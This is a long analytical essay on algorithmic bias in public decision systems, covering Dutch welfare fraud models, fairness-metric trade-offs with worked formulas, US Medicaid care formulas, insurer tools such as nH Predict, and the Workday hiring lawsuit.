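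The reporters did not know who in the data had actually broken the rules, so their tests could compare selection rates but not false positive rates. If people with poor Dutch made more reporting errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, some of the gap in selection rates would reflect a real difference in how often people broke the rules. The records could also show more fraud in some groups because the city had investigated them more. The data came from people already picked for investigation, about half of them labelled as fraud, so the exact ratios might differ across the city's whole caseload.

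Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that nobody had used it, but said that it suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove, despite changing the inputs four times. The script did not test for language bias, and the city later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

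van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have spotted the bias before launch by studying the categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That is persuasive for language and motherhood, which anyone could have questioned from the list of inputs. It is less so for the missing comments, an effect that the reporters found by running the model.

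### The SyRI ruling and the safeguards that followed

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a national system that let agencies combine records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to flag possible fraud. The government used it only in particular neighbourhoods, often ones with many residents of migrant background, so the choice of neighbourhood could act as a proxy for that background before the system had scored anyone.

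Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked, and the law had too few safeguards to make up for that. The government did not appeal. The ruling struck down only this law, so agencies could still build other models, and Rotterdam was still using its own.

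The Netherlands then adopted two main safeguards. In December 2022 the government opened a public algorithm register, where agencies describe the systems they use. The other safeguard was the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a set of questions for officials to work through before they deploy a system. Researchers at Utrecht University had developed it, and in 2022 parliament called for it to become compulsory.

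Agencies have been inconsistent in registering AI systems and assessing their risks. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register, which no law required agencies to use. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems in use. A few months earlier the data protection authority had said that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In 2025 the government concluded that another system, the tax office's Risk Analysis Model, had not complied with the privacy law in force at the time, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025).

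An assessment form also depends on what the people filling it in think to question. Van Schie and colleagues say that such tools help officials identify the laws and values at stake, but barely address the ideas about race, class and gender already built into a policy. A team that assumes single mothers need extra checking may complete the whole form without noticing that assumption. Amsterdam went much further when it tried to build a fair welfare check, and ran into the conflict between fairness measures.

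### Denmark and France

Denmark's welfare agency uses a model called Really Single to predict whether people claiming single-person benefits secretly have a partner. It gives weight to "atypical" living arrangements, which could count against multigenerational households, a common pattern among migrants. Another model, Model Abroad, scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty International describes both in GIJN's *How We Did It*. The agency refused a joint audit, and said that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty could therefore show that the design risks discrimination, but could not measure the actual outcomes as the reporters did in Rotterdam. Danish authorities dispute parts of Amnesty's findings.

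In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of the family benefits agency's scoring model and published its analysis in 2023. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. None of these inputs refers to ethnicity, but they are circumstances that lead people to claim benefits. In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the model before France's highest administrative court, arguing that it discriminates.

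## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still ranking its welfare recipients, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model meant to do a similar job fairly. The city left out sensitive traits, tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found and asked welfare recipients for advice. In 2023 it tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and it abandoned the project by the end of that year.

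Outsiders know a lot about the project because the city gave reporters the model as soon as they asked. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

### How Smart Check worked

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

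Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each input should raise or lower the risk and adds up the contributions. Staff can therefore see which inputs produced a high score. The model had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

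The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from a group with a much higher share of suspicious cases than the population it would score.

On paper, Smart Check was a decision-support tool. One official would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third, from another department, would decide on the benefit. In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the system, the city also promised training against automation bias. These were better safeguards than parents had in the childcare scandal, where officials could not see why the model had picked a file.

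### The welfare clients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. This body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates advised the city on welfare, and officials presented the plan to it in late 2021. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), which tells the city's side, credits the council with valuable input, but in March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop the project.

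Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections from the council. The council called it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. It thought processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate, and said in its letter that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

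The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on, which dealt with only the first objection. It could fairly have answered the second by saying that caseworkers already screened every application. It had no good answer to the third, since elected city councillors first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal.

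### Which errors to equalise

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of each group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation hurts the person investigated, so every group should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it measures how efficient the flags are and reveals little about their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

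City staff then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model left out nationality and gender but was still not neutral. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

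Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows below are calculated from the other rows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
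| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| Share of real cases caught (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

By most of these measures, the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. Honest non-Dutch applicants had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for honest Dutch applicants. But by the false discovery rate, it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

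### Why the measures conflict

Call the base rate p and the share of real cases caught TPR (true positive rate). FPR is the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. In any group:

- The correctly flagged make up p × TPR of the group.
- The wrongly flagged make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group.
- Wrong flags divided by correct flags equals FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), because FDR is the wrong part of all flags and 1 − FDR the correct part.

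Putting these together gives (1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR) = FDR ÷ (1 − FDR). Solving for FPR:

**FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR**

The figures in the second bullet also give the base rates, p. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is the false positive share divided by the false positive rate, or 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 0.53, so p is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 0.40, so p is 60%. As a check, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants.

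If the city had built a model with the same false discovery rate for both groups, for example 36%, that also caught half of the real cases in each, the last two terms would be identical. The first would still be 0.89 for one group and 1.48 for the other, so the false positive rates would be about 25% and 42%. The city could close that gap only by letting one of the other two measures differ between the groups. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, which makes the first term the same for both groups, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both false positive rates zero.

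The city's chosen measure has the same problem. If the same percentage of each group is wrongly flagged, but a smaller share of the non-Dutch group is honest, each honest non-Dutch applicant runs a higher risk of being flagged. With these base rates, that risk would be nearly a third higher than for an honest Dutch applicant, even if the city had equalised the false positive share perfectly.

The error rates of 47% for Dutch people and 60% for non-Dutch people seem to come from cases caseworkers had already found suspicious, because both are near a half. So they should not be taken as the rates for each group as a whole. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those applicants would turn out to have made an error, and the Dutch rate would look low. In the city's data, caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, which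 fits this explanation.

### COMPAS and the 2016 proofs

Researchers studying school and job tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, drew attention to them again. ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rates were unequal for Black and White defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, meaning that their false discovery rates were about equal.

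The formula rearranges one in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which first appeared in October 2016. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. At those rates, a tool that had the same false discovery rate for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each would have a false positive rate 63% higher for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Critics had said that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at a score of 4 out of 10, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at 7.

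She also calculated how the imbalance affects people. Suppose a high-risk label adds a year to a sentence, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points. Among people who would never have reoffended, those in the group with the higher rate serve an average of 0.2 years more, even though the tool's warnings are equally reliable for both groups.

A month before Chouldechova's paper, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Their three conditions were that a given score must correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group, that people who do reoffend must get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't must too. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal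 base rates. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to human judges and caseworkers.

Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending in these tools as a future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate rises, which affects its false positive rate through the formula. The theorem takes base rates as given, whether or not they are accurate or just.

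### What the theorem leaves possible

The 2016 theorem rules out meeting all the fairness measures at once, but a model with large gaps on several of them can often improve on all or most of them together. Lighthouse Reports compares the conflict between the measures to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. This is a common but incorrect reading of the 2016 results.

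Suppose Amsterdam had kept every flag its first model put on Dutch applicants and cancelled 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants by lottery. This would not have required a better model, and its effect is easy to calculate.

| Non-Dutch figure minus Dutch figure, in percentage points | First model | After the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0 |
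| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| Share of real cases caught | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| False discovery rate | −6.3 | −6.3 |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. The lottery would be a bad policy, since it would let people off because of their nationality and miss many real errors. But it shows that the first model was far from the theorem's limit.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that in practice people rarely need exact equality between groups and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points. Through mathematical analysis and experiments on five real datasets, they found that many models nearly equalise the false positive rate, the false discovery rate and the share of cases caught, even when base rates differ moderately. This was often easier when the agency could select only a small number of people. In *Pushing the limits of fairness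 impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) developed a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to reduce several gaps at once, with little loss of performance.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. How much this matters depends on how large a gap is tolerated, and a gap that looks small to a statistician may not look small to an applicant. Under the lottery, 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants and 26% of honest Dutch ones would still be flagged.

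The lottery also illustrates a point that Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, made in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she told Cursor, the university's news site, that there are "a billion ways" to make a model select groups equally, and that many have little to do with the reason for wanting equality. Fairness measures can show a difference between groups and its size, but not whether the difference is justified or how it affects the people it disadvantages.

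### Reweighting

Amsterdam reweighted its training data rather than using a lottery. Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others while the model is learning. In an invented example with 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones.

| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
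| Western, no error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, error | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no error | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups appear to have an error rate of 50%. An input that is merely correlated with non-Western nationality no longer helps predict errors, so the model is less likely to use it. Nationality affects the weights but is still not an input, so nobody's score depends on it directly.

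This worked on past applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. De Koning took the result as permission to continue. The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men fared as badly as before. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The city later said that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

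Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms, had warned about this kind of problem. He wrote that reweighting might help migrants on average while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly, and that such biases would be hard to detect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a related result, that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair if the groups' data differ, because some further criterion will always fail. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the proof covers any conceivable comparison, including ones that nobody has reason to care about. De Zwart's examples are groups that a city should care about, but testing ever smaller groups leaves fewer cases in each, until nobody can tell bias from chance.

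### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts disagree about the exact months. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children also did worse.

The model was also meant to reduce investigations, but it increased them. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick out applications that deserved investigation. The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. If 70 of 1,000 applicants deserved investigation, a model with the first model's error rates for Dutch people would catch 31 of them and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. The real numbers were probably less extreme, since ordinary applicants look less suspicious than people already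 under investigation. A higher threshold would have fixed much of this.

Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones in ways that upset the correction. Chance may also have played a part, because 1,600 applications is a small test. If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 80 of those 800, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags among the other 800. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrongful flags, that would fall to about 3%.

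The city's final evaluation, as Openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, is more favourable to the model than the reporters' analysis. It found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and called the bias analysis inconclusive. The reporters published their data and code, which makes their account easier to check. The pilot's design may partly explain the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If so, those reviews should have shown which method did better.

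### Stopping, and going back to caseworkers

In early November 2023 De Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning's team had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

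The project was arguably a success, because the city tested the model on a limited scale, measured the results by group, and stopped within months when they were bad. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than two years after officials had paused and reviewed it. De Koning described the city's approach as seeing whether the model would work rather than insisting that it must.

I find this defence mostly right about the pilot but less convincing about what came before it. Impact assessments, expert advice and a bias test on old applications had all encouraged the city to go ahead, and only live use exposed the problems. In the meantime, some of the people wrongly flagged were investigated. The Participation Council, which had predicted that the system would discriminate, could reasonably say that the city might have learned this with less harm by listening to it.

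Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. No screening method could meet that standard, including review by caseworkers. The city had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and the 2016 theorem applies to caseworkers as much as to software. A more useful rule would have set in advance how large a gap between groups was tolerable, and split incoming applications at random between the model and the caseworkers.

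Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision" because the city returned to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single model applies the same bias to every applicant, while caseworkers' biases vary and colleagues may correct them. That is still a reason to measure both, and Amsterdam had made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

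De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit, and it would matter much less which group had more false positives. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. By then, the city had repeatedly postponed a report it had promised on bias among its caseworkers.

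## Home-care hours and treatment limits set by formula in the United States

In January 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should get and began using a formula instead. The change affected ARChoices, a program under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. ARChoices pays for help with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed, so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It had about 8,800 members in 2018.

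Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum. In 2016 an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed in the answers and told her she would get 32, although her condition had not improved. Lecher (2018) reports in the Verge article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that hundreds of people complained of cuts they could not understand.

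### From answers to hours

Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and set the hours herself. The state then moved to a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. From 2016 she only collected the answers, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people facing cuts. The new method had four steps:

1. The nurse scores the person on each question. For most daily tasks the scale runs from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence).
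2. The software uses about 60 of the answers, on things like eating, fever and ventilator use.
3. A flowchart sorts the person into one of 23 groups.
4. Each group has a fixed number of hours a week.

InterRAI, an international network of health researchers, designed the groups and worked out how much care each needs relative to the others. Arkansas's Department of Human Services set the actual hours, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. Limits set by a tight budget could therefore look to recipients like a medical finding.

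Tiers also magnify small differences in scores. For some people, scoring 3 (limited assistance) instead of 4 (extensive assistance) on one of a handful of questions meant losing dozens of hours a month, and two careful nurses could easily disagree on which score to give. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who sued the state, said that the same people got wildly different scores from one assessment to the next without any change in their condition. Brant Fries, InterRAI's president, replied that studies suggest this is rare, though he accepted that "there are always people at the margin". One assessor recorded that a person with an amputation had no foot problems.

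The state defended the formula as more objective than nurses, whose decisions it said were open to favouritism. That is a fair concern about any system that relies on discretion, but recipients said the state had no evidence of such bias. In May 2016 the department found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. It said many others had gained hours, but it published nothing on the size of the changes. Most of the roughly 100 people who contacted Legal Aid had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of them, though people with large cuts are also the most likely to call a lawyer. The plaintiffs in one case described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatment, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

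### Errors found in court

Legal Aid sued in federal court in 2016. During the trial, De Liban asked Fries to sort one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, into a group by hand. Fries's answer did not match the software's, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the department had used the wrong calculation.

The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of recipients, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version. The vendor did admit to coding cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few.

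The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, so the department was in no position to notice the formula's mistakes. Appeals did not expose them either. At one point only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. That record could have made the formula look nearly always right. In internal emails, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cerebral palsy error, which the department had not known about.

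### What the Arkansas judges required

The federal judge ruled for the recipients in November 2016, finding that the state had not properly explained the cuts. The department began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since the previous year, then went back to using the formula. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, lost them again under the new notices, and got them back while she was appealing.

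Seven recipients sued in a separate state court case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They said their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They argued that the department had adopted the formula without telling the public that it was changing the method. In November 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula on anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

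The department adopted an emergency rule within days, and Griffen held the department in contempt, a finding the supreme court reversed 5–2 in 2019. The department then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 members were overdue for assessment.

De Liban has said that a court threw out the algorithm, but that was true for only about five months. Griffen objected to how the state had adopted the formula and did not rule that it was inaccurate, so the state could satisfy him by announcing the same formula correctly. De Liban had argued that the department could go back to relying on nurses in the meantime, but the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

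In January 2019 Arkansas switched to a different tool after pressure from legislators. The new tool classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's own account, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Three of them sued. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, including $120,000 for each plaintiff, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). Anyone who appeals on time now keeps their existing care until the hearing unless they opt out. Previously people had to ask to keep it, and the three plaintiffs went several months without help to bathe or get out of bed even though they had asked.

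### Idaho's budget tool

In the Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the judge went further and examined how the state had built its formula. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home. An assessor ticked boxes on a form, and the software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made other adjustments to reach the final amount.

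Around 2011, a new formula in Idaho cut some budgets for people with developmental disabilities by as much as 42%. When people asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 and won an order that stopped the cuts and restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

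In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), Judge B. Lynn Winmill described what had gone wrong. The state had started with 3,512 people's records and could use only 733, or 21%. (Winmill put the unused share at 66%, apparently leaving out the 1,300 or so records the state had discarded first.) One record showed a yearly budget of $24 million. The state argued that 733 records were still a statistically adequate sample. But sample size does not help if the missing records differ from the rest, and one region was substantially underrepresented.

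State officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The state had never checked how many people had inadequate budgets.

Anyone who appealed had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase the state had not defined. If they lost the first review, they were not told why. They could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because its publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone to help them appeal.

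Winmill weighed what people stood to lose, the risk of mistakes and the cost of better procedures, which is the usual American test for due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the state. (Europeans base similar claims to an explanation on data protection law.) He ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it took people's benefits arbitrarily. He also rejected the state's third draft of its notice letter, because it could still leave people guessing why their budget had fallen. He ordered the state to produce plans to:

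- let people see the scoring booklet and use it at a hearing
- make sure each person had a competent representative before a cut was confirmed
- define "health and safety" and the documents needed to prove it
- improve the tool and test it regularly

These orders addressed the substance of the problem, but carrying them out has been very slow. In the settlement, the state agreed to keep existing budgets in place while it designed a new tool, which the judge thought might take two years. The state planned to launch one in June 2022, but the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns, according to an account filed with the Idaho Legislature (2026). The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process. By late 2025 the state had still not introduced a fair system, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

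### nH Predict and the 90% error rate

Private insurers face similar complaints. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, lets them run plans called Medicare Advantage. After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a tool called nH Predict. Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit say the tool compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients and gives a target discharge date (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). They also say the company set targets that discouraged staff from departing from the prediction. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

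The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) puts the tool's error rate at 90%, a figure many news stories have repeated. This is the share of *appealed* denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. The other 99,800 denials would go unreviewed, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed ones were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

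People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%, but the appeals data aren't enough to estimate how far below. Some very sick patients with good cases will not have appealed. A reversal also doesn't show that the software made a mistake, since the appeal may include new medical records. The figure also leaves out patients whose care the insurer kept paying for.

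The same caution applies to Idaho, where staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered before the state abolished that step. In Arkansas, appeals understated the errors, since nearly all of them failed while the software was giving hundreds of people the wrong hours. To measure UnitedHealth's error rate, the company or a court-appointed expert would have to review a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed.

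Judge John Tunheim dismissed the negligence and consumer protection claims in February 2025 but let the breach of contract claim continue (Hilton, *Minnesota judge*). The plan documents had told customers that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court has since allowed the plaintiffs to demand internal documents about how the company used the tool (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In May 2026 it reset the timetable for the class action, and it has not yet ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations about the tool.

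### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny or reduce care as not medically necessary. Insurers may still use software, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and cannot rely only on group data. A discharge date based solely on similar patients would violate this rule. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Medicare has a similar rule for private plans. The journalist Casey Ross, who investigated nH Predict, told Marketplace that insurers must involve a person in these decisions and cannot leave them to their own algorithm.

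There is little evidence yet on whether these laws change what insurers do. One reason for doubt is that a clinician can sign a denial without considering it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the patients had already received the care. California's law does not set a minimum review time or require the clinician to record a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation.

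Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants regulators to require safety testing before insurers use such software, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*. Winmill similarly ordered Idaho to test its budget tool. Testing would catch errors like the missing diabetes score, which a clinician looking at one patient could easily miss.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

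Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone. On 1 January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections into the spine, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The case for the pilot is that paying doctors for each service, as Medicare does, encourages them to order too many.

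Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that a clinician must review every denial. But the companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay for a request. They lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal, which is a weak deterrent when few people appeal. If a company wrongly denies 100 requests and only five patients appeal, all successfully, it still gets paid for the other 95.

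Between January and March, Medicare officials wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs and missing paperwork, and questioned patterns in their denials. The clinician requirement had evidently not prevented those patterns. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the program's records and found widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026).

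The pilot has reduced treatment. In a study published in JAMA in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The data covered patients with all kinds of insurance, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

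Medicare chose these procedures because they often do little good, so some of the drop is probably the waste officials wanted to cut. But some patients benefit from them, and a count of procedures cannot show whether a doctor decided not to request a useless injection or a patient gave up on a useful one after weeks of delay.

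## Hiring software and the lawsuit against Workday

Employers, like Medicare, buy much of their screening software from outside companies, and American courts are still deciding whether a rejected applicant can sue the seller. The main case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

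### How software screens applicants

Knock-out questions are the simplest kind of screening. The employer sets a requirement, such as a nursing licence or the right to work in the country, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. Other software compares each résumé with the job advertisement and produces a match score. Older tools mostly counted shared keywords. Newer ones try to infer skills, or give both texts to a language model that returns a score and a short summary. The recruiter then sees a ranked list. Some employers also use automated interviews, in which a synthetic voice or face asks set questions and software may score the answers.

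A rejection that follows directly from a knock-out question or a low score is an automated decision. A ranking is formally decision support, but if 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads 50 résumés, the software has in practice rejected most of the others.

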